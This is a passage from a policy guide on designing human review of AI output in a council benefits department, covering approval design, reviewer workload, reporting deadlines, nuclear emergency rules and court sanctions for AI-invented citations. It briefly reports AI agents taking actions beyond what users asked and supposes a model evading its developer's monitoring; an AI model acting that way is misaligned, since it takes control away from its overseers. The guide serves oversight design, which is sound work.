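Users can also decide in advance what an assistant may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an AI check, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading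 private data.

The group with standing rules stopped only about 40% of the seven overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed each action. People in the standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. They then personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The people who reviewed each action had only 18 to supervise, so they may not have had time to tire as Anthropic's testers did.

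The most useful lesson for the council is to ask for fewer approvals and give more information with each. It should also settle what it can beforehand, so that an agent never asks whether it may delete a claimant's record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that each request show whether the action can be undone. This would help users decide which requests to review more slowly.

### Four ways to specify the check

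Projects could add reviewers instead of improving the review, but often only one person reviews a change. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology found that 78.9% of 25,264 code changes written by agents had each been handled by only one developer, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Projects accepted about 81% of the changes handled by one person and 80% of those handled by several. The study didn't follow the code after acceptance, so it can't show whether the extra people caught more bugs.

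A drafter can make one person's check more specific in at least four ways.

| Act | With a benefit letter | Errors it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Work out the sum before seeing the AI's figure | Any that the reviewer wouldn't make herself | Most of the time that the AI was meant to save |
| Open the source | Compare each figure with its entry in the file | Figures that don't match the file, but not errors in the file | A few minutes per letter |
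| State a reason | Write down why the letter is right | Few, unless the reason has to cite the file | A minute per letter, and a growing stock of standard phrases |
| Sample in depth | Rework ten letters out of 100 from scratch | Nearly all of those in the sample | Errors in the other 90 go out |

**Judging first** has direct experimental support, with a drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, including one that required them to decide first without it. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations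 did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a department should expect complaints.

Recording the reviewer's answer before she sees the AI's also lets an auditor see when she changed her mind afterwards, and later whether she was right to. This suits a yes-or-no decision or a number, but for a three-page letter it would mean writing the letter twice.

**Opening the source** did best in Lijo's test, again with AI reviewers. In the comparison of honest and misleading error rates, the model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it looked up no such line. When Lijo limited lookups, the model caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, enough to cover every line.

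People are more likely than a model to misread a figure they have looked up, so the council shouldn't expect 20 out of 20. But it can make the check easier by placing the entry from the file beside each figure in the draft. That entry has to come straight from the file, because if the AI extracts it, the caseworker is comparing two outputs of the same system.

**Stating a reason** has the weakest support. The accountability experiments described earlier gave mixed results. Lijo's models wrote sensible remarks about unverified claims without checking any of them, and a busy caseworker can learn to do the same. A reason is worth requiring only if it includes something the reviewer could have found only by checking, such as the date of the file entry that supports the sum.

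**Sampling in depth** appeals to people who have tried to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 82 AI-graded test answers and 20 minutes to check the grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. But the workshops were about software design, and the participants' preferences don't show which method catches the most errors.

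Whether a reviewer should skim everything or read a sample closely can depend on how well she picks the sample, as some invented figures show. A caseworker has 100 minutes to check 100 letters, five of which are wrong. If she skims each for a minute and notices one error in five, she stops one wrong letter. If she instead spends ten minutes on each of ten random letters and finds 90% of the errors in them, she stops 0.45 on average. But if she picks the ten riskiest letters and they contain half of the errors, she stops more than two.

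A random sample is still useful for measuring the error rate, as it was for the insurer's unreviewed decisions. The caseworker who skims corrects one letter in 100, so she may think the error rate is 1% when it is 5%. She will then trust the system too much, as Lijo's misinformed reviewers did. It makes sense to open the source for every letter where an error would be serious, and to rework a small random sample of the rest.

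### What to write instead of "review"

For a figure that someone can look up, the council can combine two of these methods with little extra effort. The form hides the AI's figure until the caseworker has typed in the one from the file, so it can't anchor her and she can't approve the letter without looking the figure up. Checking a judgement takes longer because she has to reach her own conclusion before she sees the system's. In both cases, the form also needs an option for saying that she couldn't complete the check, because offering only "approve" and "reject" encourages her to guess.

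| What the AI produces | Wording in place of "review" |
|---|---|
| A fact in a letter, such as a sum of money | "Find each figure in the claimant's file and type it into the form, with the date of the entry. The form will then show the AI's figure. If they differ, or you can't find the entry, hold the letter." |
| A judgement, such as a fraud ranking | "Read the claimant's record. Before opening the ranking, enter 'investigate', 'do not investigate' or 'cannot tell', and the fact that decided it. If you change your answer afterwards, enter the fact that changed it." |
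| An action by an agent, such as changing a payment | "Read what will change, for which claimant, and whether you can reverse it. If the request doesn't tell you all three, refuse it." |
| Many low-stakes letters | "Each week, rework ten letters that the system has picked at random, using only the claimant's file. Then compare them with the letters we sent and record every difference." |

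## Timeframes: deadlines, minimum times and waiting periods

A caseworker who has to check every figure in a letter against the claimant's file needs several minutes per letter. If her manager also wants the day's letters sent by five o'clock, the deadline may determine how she checks them, regardless of the instructions on her form. Rules use time in at least five ways, and the word "promptly" doesn't specify which one applies.

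| Use of time | What the benefits department might write | What starts the clock | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A second caseworker approves any letter above £500 before it goes out | Nothing, because there is no time limit | The letter stays in the queue |
| Maximum time to respond | A caseworker checks each letter within one working day | The system saves the draft | Unclear, unless the rule settles it |
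| Minimum time to review | Each check takes at least four minutes | The caseworker opens the claimant's file | The letter stays unapproved |
| Waiting period | A new model drafts no real letters for ten working days | The supplier's test results arrive | The new model starts work |
| Expiry date | An exception from the check lasts 30 days | The head of payments signs it | The exception ends and the check resumes |

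A deadline should start from an event that leaves a record and doesn't depend on the person who has to meet the deadline. If the one-day limit ran from the moment a caseworker opened the letter, an unopened letter would never be late. A caseworker can get around a minimum time by opening the file and waiting four minutes without reading it. The minimum is still useful for exposing impossible speeds, such as the 1.2 seconds per case at Cigna.

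Prior approval and a waiting period both delay an action, but only approval requires somebody to agree to it. *Appendix E to Part 50* of the US Code of Federal Regulations uses both for nuclear power plants. A plant must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before replacing its whole scheme for classifying emergencies, but it only has to submit a new estimate of evacuation time at least 180 days before using it. A waiting period is only useful if someone examines the change in the meantime and has the power to block it. The same applies to the 14 days that Anthropic plans to wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

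### Stopping or proceeding by default

A maximum time is the only one of the five without an obvious default. If the working day ends before anyone has checked the letter, the department can hold it, send it or pass it to a manager. Passing it on only postpones the choice between holding and sending it, because the manager may be away too.

The formula for review thresholds can roughly indicate whether a letter should wait for a check. Suppose 5% of repayment demands are wrong, each wrong one costs £400 to put right, and a check fixes 60% of errors. Sending a demand unchecked then does £12 of avoidable harm on average. Leaving aside the cost of the check, the demand should wait if a day's delay does less harm than that, which it almost certainly does. But delaying a letter that releases an emergency payment may do far more than £12 of harm to a claimant with no money for food. Some American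 states similarly treat a prior authorization request as granted if the insurer misses its deadline, so that the patient doesn't suffer for the insurer's delay.

Holding letters by default also makes missed checks visible, because unchecked letters pile up and people complain. If letters go out by default, the lack of an objection could mean that a caseworker found nothing wrong or that nobody looked. But a growing pile puts pressure on caseworkers to approve letters without reading them.

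The NRC combined two defaults in one rule, which it proposed in the Federal Register (2025) on 3 December. The rule would take effect on 8 January 2026 unless the agency received a "significant adverse comment" by 2 January. To qualify, a comment had to explain why the rule was inappropriate or wouldn't work without a change. The proposal drew 16 comments, and on 8 January the NRC confirmed the effective date but withdrew part of the rule.

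Under the rule, some older regulations lapse after a year unless the NRC extends them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, they expire on 8 January 2027, and the NRC plans to give all its future regulations a conditional expiry date no more than five years away. The regulations it first selected included one that made applicants assess whether their reactor design would withstand the impact of a large airliner. The NRC described many of its selections as outdated, seldom used or duplicates of other rules, so losing them may matter little.

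Still, automatic expiry suits permissions better than safety rules. When an exception from the letter check expires, caseworkers go back to checking, but if the check itself expires, they stop, perhaps only because a busy manager forgot a date. The department should put expiry dates on exceptions and give the rule a review date instead, so that it stays in force until somebody decides to drop it.

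### How many reviews fit into a day

Suppose the system drafts 720 letters a day and each needs a four-minute check. That is 48 hours of work. A caseworker has perhaps six productive hours a day after calls, meetings and breaks, so the department needs eight of them. In general, *N* outputs a day at *t* minutes each require

*N* × *t* / (60 × *h*)

reviewers with *h* productive hours each.

With four caseworkers, the department has 24 hours of checking time a day, or two minutes per letter. If each check takes four minutes, they check 360 letters a day and the queue grows by the same number. After a five-day week, 1,800 letters are waiting, and a new one has five working days of checks ahead of it. The department can't keep both the four-minute check and the one-day limit.

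Caseworkers will usually shorten the four-minute check rather than send a letter late, because a manager sees a late letter at once, while a hurried check leads to a complaint weeks later, if at all. In Lijo's model, where a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error, cutting the check from four minutes to two reduces the share of errors found from 55% to 33%. If 5% of the letters are wrong, there are 36 errors a day, and caseworkers miss about 24 of them instead of 16. The log still records all 720 checks as completed on time.

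Eight caseworkers are barely enough. If one is ill for a week, the other seven check 630 letters a day and leave 90 unchecked, so 450 are waiting by Friday. When she comes back, the team can only keep up with new letters, so the backlog never shrinks. Ten caseworkers could check 900 a day. They could cover one absence without a backlog or, with all ten working, clear 450 waiting letters in two and a half days.

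A department that can't afford ten caseworkers could have four spend four minutes on each of the 360 riskiest letters. As with the choice between skimming and sampling, the result depends on how well they pick the letters. By Lijo's model, the 360 have to contain more than about 60% of the errors for this to catch more than a two-minute check of every letter would. The department also needs a manager who will admit that half the letters go out unchecked.

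The rule can protect the check by stating what has to change when there is too much work, for example, "If more than one day's letters are waiting, the head of payments adds reviewers or pauses the system the same day. Caseworkers do not shorten the check."

### Legal clocks for reporting incidents

Laws on AI incidents mostly set deadlines. The table compares these deadlines with the EU's older rule on personal data breaches in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

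| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers, to a state oversight office | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
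| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | Dated 2 August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
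| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that control personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | Becoming aware of the breach | In force since 2018 |

The limits are hard to compare because the laws cover different events. In California, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code of practice gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft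 of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. New York's 72 hours are much shorter than California's 15 days, a difference that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights. But suppose a model evades its developer's monitoring on 1 March, an engineer notices strange logs on 20 March, and an investigation confirms the cause on 5 April. If "discovering" means noticing the logs, the report to California is due by 4 April. If New York's 72 hours start only when the company determines what happened, the report there isn't due until 8 April, and the company could delay it further by investigating slowly.

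Counting from the incident would be worse, because the 15 days would have run out on 16 March, before anyone had noticed the incident. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53's limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery.

### Declaring an emergency at a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants have a stricter rule for when a clock starts. Operators sort emergencies into four classes, which Wake County's *Classifications of Nuclear Plant Emergencies* explains for local residents. An "unusual event" can be as minor as a threat of severe weather, while an "alert" involves something that affects or could affect the reactor's safety. Neither requires the public to do anything. In a "site area emergency", such as a major leak of reactor coolant, sirens are the signal for residents to turn on the radio or television. A "general emergency" means a radioactive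 release could affect people outside the plant.

Each plant's operator sets out in advance which conditions trigger which class. These "emergency action levels" are based on instrument readings, such as the pressure in the containment building, and on radiation monitoring. The operator agrees on the first set with state and local authorities, the NRC approves it, and the operator reviews the levels with those authorities every year. Staff on shift can therefore compare a reading with a list instead of debating how serious the situation is.

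The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The plant must be able to assess, classify and declare the emergency within 15 minutes of the moment when its operators have indications that a reading has passed an action level.
2. It must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring.
3. It must tell the NRC straight after that, and no later than one hour after declaring, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

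The first 15-minute period starts when the evidence is available, even if nobody has understood it yet. Staff who overlook a gauge for ten minutes have only five left. Appendix E also forbids operators to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid declaring an emergency. They may still take urgent steps to protect the public before declaring, as long as the delay doesn't deny the authorities the chance to act.

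One weakness of the system is that only drills have tested its most serious class, the general emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* says that no American plant has had one since regulators set the criteria after Three Mile Island.

The limits may also rest on outdated science. NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) traces the 15-minute notification limit to a 1975 study, which assumed that radioactive material could escape as little as 30 minutes after an accident began. On that assumption, a plant that used both of its 15-minute allowances in full would notify the state about when the release started. More recent studies suggest there would be more time. The NRC has said it will consider the issue when it revises its rules. In July 2026, as part of a larger package, it proposed letting all reactor types use performance-based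 emergency planning, in which plants demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises (NRC, 2026).

The starting event is the part the council can use. Its rule could read, "If two letters in one day contain a figure that differs from the file, the duty caseworker pauses the system within 15 minutes of the second entry in the log, without waiting to find the cause." Because the time of the entry is on record, the caseworker can't postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide.

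### Do short clocks produce bad reports?

Companies that have to report quickly often complain that they don't yet know what happened. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, says teams had to send incomplete information to meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches likely to pose a high risk. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the EU's data protection authorities supported both changes, which were still proposals.

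An extra day will help some teams, but investigating a serious breach can take weeks, so a 96-hour report will often be incomplete too. A better solution is to ask for less at first and more later. The GDPR already lets organisations supply the information in phases, and Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report. California's short first report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the text on CounselStack.

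The code of practice also sets deadlines for follow-up reports. A developer updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California a developer may amend its first report but doesn't have to, so a thin first report could remain the only one.

Nuclear operators also report in stages. After the first call, they must immediately report any worsening, the results of their assessments and anything about the plant's behaviour that they don't understand. Because they can say they don't know the cause, they are much less tempted to guess. The quick call seems less valuable for lesser events, which operators must phone in within one, four or eight hours. When the NRC (2021) collected comments on dropping these calls, several industry commenters said they learned about problems at other plants mainly from the written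 reports that follow.

Staged reporting has drawbacks. An incident that takes 20 weeks to resolve would require about six reports under the code, and the engineers investigating it would probably have to write them. Regulators may also act on an early report that turns out to be wrong.

This second problem is the more serious one, and the nuclear case shows how to limit it. Under current NRC guidance, when a plant declares a general emergency, the same 15-minute notification should also recommend what the public should do. A commenter told the agency that local authorities then have another 15 minutes to decide, and suggested allowing more time if it would lead to better decisions. Evacuation can also do harm, and Thomas McKenna, whose petition prompted the NRC's review, argued that it could kill more people than the radiation would. The NRC agreed that the timing of these recommendations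 could be improved. An unnecessary phone call does little harm, but an evacuation can't be undone, so it makes sense to give the evacuation decision a separate, longer deadline whenever the accident allows.

The benefits department could do the same on a smaller scale. Within an hour of pausing the system, the duty caseworker reports which letters are affected and whether any have gone out, and may answer "not known yet". The head of payments then has five working days to find the cause and decide whether to write to every claimant who received an affected letter.

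## Consequences: what follows when a limit is crossed or a rule is broken

When two wrong figures appear in the log on the same day, the council's duty caseworker has 15 minutes to pause the letter system. Suppose she sees the second entry but leaves the system running because she dreads the backlog. Someone now has to stop the letters, and someone has to decide what to do about her. People call both "consequences", but many policies provide only for the second. A clause such as "breaches may lead to disciplinary action" covers what happens to the caseworker but not how the letters are stopped.

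| | Action at a threshold | Penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit the harm now | Discourage the same conduct later |
| What someone must establish | A count or a reading | What the person did, and why |
| Time needed | Minutes | Days or weeks, since the person deserves a hearing |
| Who acts | Software, or whoever is on duty | A manager who wasn't involved |
| Example | The system stops drafting letters | A formal warning for deleting a log entry to avoid a pause |

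The action can be milder than shutting the system down. The department could restrict the system to letters that contain no sums, escalate doubtful letters to a senior caseworker, or report the errors to the supplier and keep using the system. Frontier developers also choose among responses, such as pausing a training run or holding back a model.

Penalties can undermine these actions. If the director counts every pause against the head of payments, the head has a reason to discourage staff from logging a second error. Triggering a pause should therefore carry no blame.

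### Deciding before the alarm

When an alarm goes off, the people present know little about the cause and have a lot to lose by stopping. Claimants are waiting, and the supplier may be insisting that the alarm is a fluke. If the rule already specifies the action, the duty caseworker doesn't have to argue about whether to stop. Better still, the software could count the mismatches and automatically stop drafting.

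The threshold for an automatic stop has to suit the system's normal error rate. Suppose the system drafts 200 letters a day, caseworkers find every error, and two errors in one day trigger a pause. If one letter in 1,000 is normally wrong, chance alone will trigger the pause about once in 57 working days, which is tolerable. If one in 100 is normally wrong, it will happen on about three days in five, and staff will soon find a way to disable the pause. At that higher error rate, the threshold would need to be six errors to keep false alarms about as rare as in the first case.

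The rule must also state who can restart the system and what evidence they need. If 50 test letters contain no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free letters.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent legal cases, complete with names and quotations, and people file briefs that cite them. Courts have mostly relied on penalties to deal with this well-documented failure. Under Rule 11, a procedural rule in American federal courts, whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them.

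The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which two New York lawyers stood by cases that ChatGPT had made up. The table shows how courts have responded since. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) is the source for *Flycatcher*, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) is the source for the last row. The other details come from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

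| Case | Date | Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | Made misleading statements to the court about the cases | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Noticed the problem, kept quiet, then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them | $110,204, the largest sum for an American lawyer as of October 2026 |
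| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York | February and October 2026 | Filed false citations three times, once in reply to the court's questions about them | The client lost by default; the lawyer owes $38,878 in fees and costs |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | Was not forthcoming when asked | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | Failed to disclose the use of AI when correcting the brief | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
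| Ohio Supreme Court | November 2026 | Was dishonest about four invented cases, among other violations | Indefinite suspension |

The heaviest penalties have grown much faster than the typical one. The Oregon sum is 22 times the penalty in *Mata*, but Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American cases in which a lawyer had to pay, less than the *Mata* lawyers paid. These sums include awards of legal fees as well as fines. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and 116 record a professional sanction.

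The sanction depends heavily on how the lawyer responds once the problem is noticed. The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both wrote that more openness might have led to a lighter sanction. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and likewise found that concealment, delay and blaming others often affected the severity. A suspension in one court can also lead to suspension elsewhere. After the Ninth Circuit suspended one lawyer for six months, the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended the same lawyer from the immigration courts for six months in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026).

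In the database compiled by the researcher Charlotin, people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, and those in the spring 2026 listings mostly received warnings. The same listings include a Georgia prosecutor whom the state's Supreme Court barred from appearing before it for six months, and a Canadian arbitrator whose award a Québec court annulled. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge in October 2026, after the judge issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with AI and that contained an invented precedent and fictitious witnesses. Reassigning the case protected the parties without fining anybody, so it was closer to a threshold action than to a penalty.

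Similar conduct can lead to very different results. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to be more predictable by setting penalties in advance at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. According to ComplexDiscovery, a lawyer with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations would have owed $16,500 on that scale, but the court ordered him to pay $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures.

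### Have the sanctions worked?

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide. The quarterly numbers for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by that date. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Part of the fall may be due to decisions reaching the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. By the following November, the total excluding 2026 cases was about 940, roughly a third higher. The third quarter needs only 16% more cases to match the current figure for the second. But the fourth quarter is on pace for about 200 cases, and late additions would have to nearly double that to match the third quarter, so some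 of the decline is probably real.

Whether sanctions caused this is unclear. *Mata* was famous by the summer of 2023, yet American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the rise doesn't show that sanctions failed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have concluded that lighter measures didn't deter people. Research cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also casts doubt on Charlotin's explanation, because it found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. But lawyers may have moved to tools that look up cases, which a test of the models alone would miss.

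The database can't settle the question. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where the use of AI was only alleged. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored, and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the rate of fakes can't be calculated. A useful test would compare random samples of briefs from Oregon and similar states, before and after Oregon set its penalties.

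Penalties did not deter some people. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a court imposed a financial penalty and banned further motions. Many new motions followed anyway, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication.

Court filing systems could automatically look up every cited case and return a brief when they can't find one. In an analysis of 3,609 errors reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), about 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, which a lookup would find. Another 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations, both of which need a closer check. Some genuine decisions would be missing from the court's index, so filers would need a way to supply a copy. Nobody would have to prove bad faith before a brief is returned, and the lookup would also help people without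 lawyers, who usually can't afford a commercial legal database.

### Switching off AI in US agencies

A US federal rule specifies what an agency must do when its use of AI falls short, but sets no penalty. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office (OMB), covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Having a human in the process doesn't exempt a system. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" it.

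Agencies had 365 days to document that they had put these practices in place. OMB issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025 (Jordan, 2025, *Accelerating Federal AI*), so the deadline fell on 3 April 2026. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. These conditions are better than most organisations write. The exemption for pilot projects is looser. Pilots must be of "limited scale and duration", but the memorandum sets no maximum for either, so a pilot could run for years.

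The bigger weakness is that the stop isn't automatic. The Chief AI Officer oversees compliance and grants waivers, but is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to keep systems running. Someone who wasn't involved in developing a system must review its impact assessment, but that reviewer only comments, and another official accepts the risk.

Outsiders will also struggle to tell how often agencies have obeyed the order to stop. The memorandum requires agencies to publish waivers, decisions that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact, and a yearly inventory of AI uses. It doesn't require them to publish a list of the systems they stopped for failing the minimum practices. A reader who notices that a system has disappeared from the 2026 inventory can't tell whether it failed or its contract ran out.

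### Fines in the AI laws

The laws on frontier AI rely more on financial penalties. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, it is €35 million or 7%.

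For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal less than an hour of sales. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, or 11 days of sales, and a fine of 7% would equal almost 26 days. A company that expects to earn millions by releasing a model a week early has little financial reason to fear the American penalties, although bad publicity and lawsuits may worry it more.

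These powers are so new that they have little enforcement record. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before August 2026. A first year with little enforcement wouldn't prove much. The first large fine under the GDPR, €50 million against Google in France, came eight months after that law began to apply.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power. If a model turned out to be dangerous, being able to stop its distribution would matter more than the size of any later fine.

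### How likely and how large

The standard economic model of punishment comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a person weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes a lawyer 90 minutes, worth $450, and an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a fake. Courts notice half of the fakes. If 27% of the lawyers they catch have to pay, as in the American entries, and the payment is the median $3,000, skipping the check costs her about $40 on average. Either doubling the payment or noticing every fake would raise that to $81, still far below $450. Lawyers who check must therefore do so mainly because they fear suspension or embarrassment, or take pride in their work.

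Real people don't seem to respond equally to the two changes. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the evidence of deterrence is much more consistent for a higher chance of being caught than for longer prison sentences. Most of that research concerns police and prisons, so it may not carry over to lawyers or caseworkers. Even in criminal justice, making punishment more certain has had mixed results. A Hawaiian programme that gave people on probation a few days in jail promptly after every violation cut new arrests by more than half in a 2009 trial, but a later trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no overall reduction.

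A small, predictable fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy. Oregon's price list carries some of this risk, though lawyers are less likely to see a fine as an ordinary purchase when it comes with a public finding that they invented authorities.

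Becker's logic also implies that when people often escape detection, the penalty has to exceed the harm. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies a version of this to contracts for human oversight of AI. A client can't see whether a supplier's experts can still catch the AI's mistakes, so the supplier promises to pay if the work fails. If the client can prove only 60% of failures, the payment has to be about 1.67 times the loss (1/0.6) to cover the client's losses on average. But courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that far exceeds the loss.

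Bauer assumes that a court will enforce such a promise in full if it accepts that keeping human experts capable is a legitimate interest, and will otherwise award only compensation. But a court can recognize that interest only if such promises already work in the market, so low expectations of enforcement can sustain themselves. In Bauer's figures for England, once people expect courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the loss, the market falls to compensation alone. If insurers caused the fall by withdrawing cover, restoring the cover doesn't reverse it.

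A computer has checked the model's core logic, but not its assumptions. Bauer chose the parameters from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has accepted the interest in question. As the paper discloses, Bauer founded and runs a compliance consultancy, Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and has published a book for practitioners that draws on the work. The model does not cover regulators' fines or how an employer should treat its staff.

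### Error, risky habit and recklessness

Safety specialists use an approach to staff called "just culture". In the version that David Marx set out for hospitals in 2001, the response depends on the kind of conduct. If someone makes an unintended error, such as typing £190 for £910, the manager should console her and look for a way to make the error harder to repeat. If she has a risky habit, meaning a shortcut whose danger she no longer notices, such as copying last month's figure because it rarely changes, the manager should coach her and remove whatever rewards the shortcut. The manager should punish only recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, for instance by approving a whole queue unopened after a warning.

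The outcome of a breach shouldn't affect how it is categorized. If two caseworkers copy last month's figure and only one of the resulting letters causes an eviction, both had the same habit. If most of the team does it, the quota is probably at fault, and punishing one caseworker would make her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system failure she had little control over.

The same conduct can change category as knowledge spreads. A lawyer who trusted ChatGPT's citations in early 2023 may not have known that it could invent them. After thousands of reported cases, that excuse is much weaker from a lawyer, though still believable from someone representing himself. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* had already received a warning when he filed another invented case.

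Sidney Dekker, who has written a book on just culture, objects that someone with power draws the lines between these categories, usually after learning how badly things turned out. This is a serious problem for a council whose head of payments would be judging her own staff. She could ask two managers from other departments to decide instead, based on an account of what the caseworker did that leaves out the outcome. They would still disagree sometimes, but hindsight would influence them less.

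### Do harsh penalties backfire?

Many of the court cases involve people who hid mistakes, but the cases can't show that harsh penalties led them to do so. The database includes only people who were caught, and some of them would have lied to avoid even a small fine.

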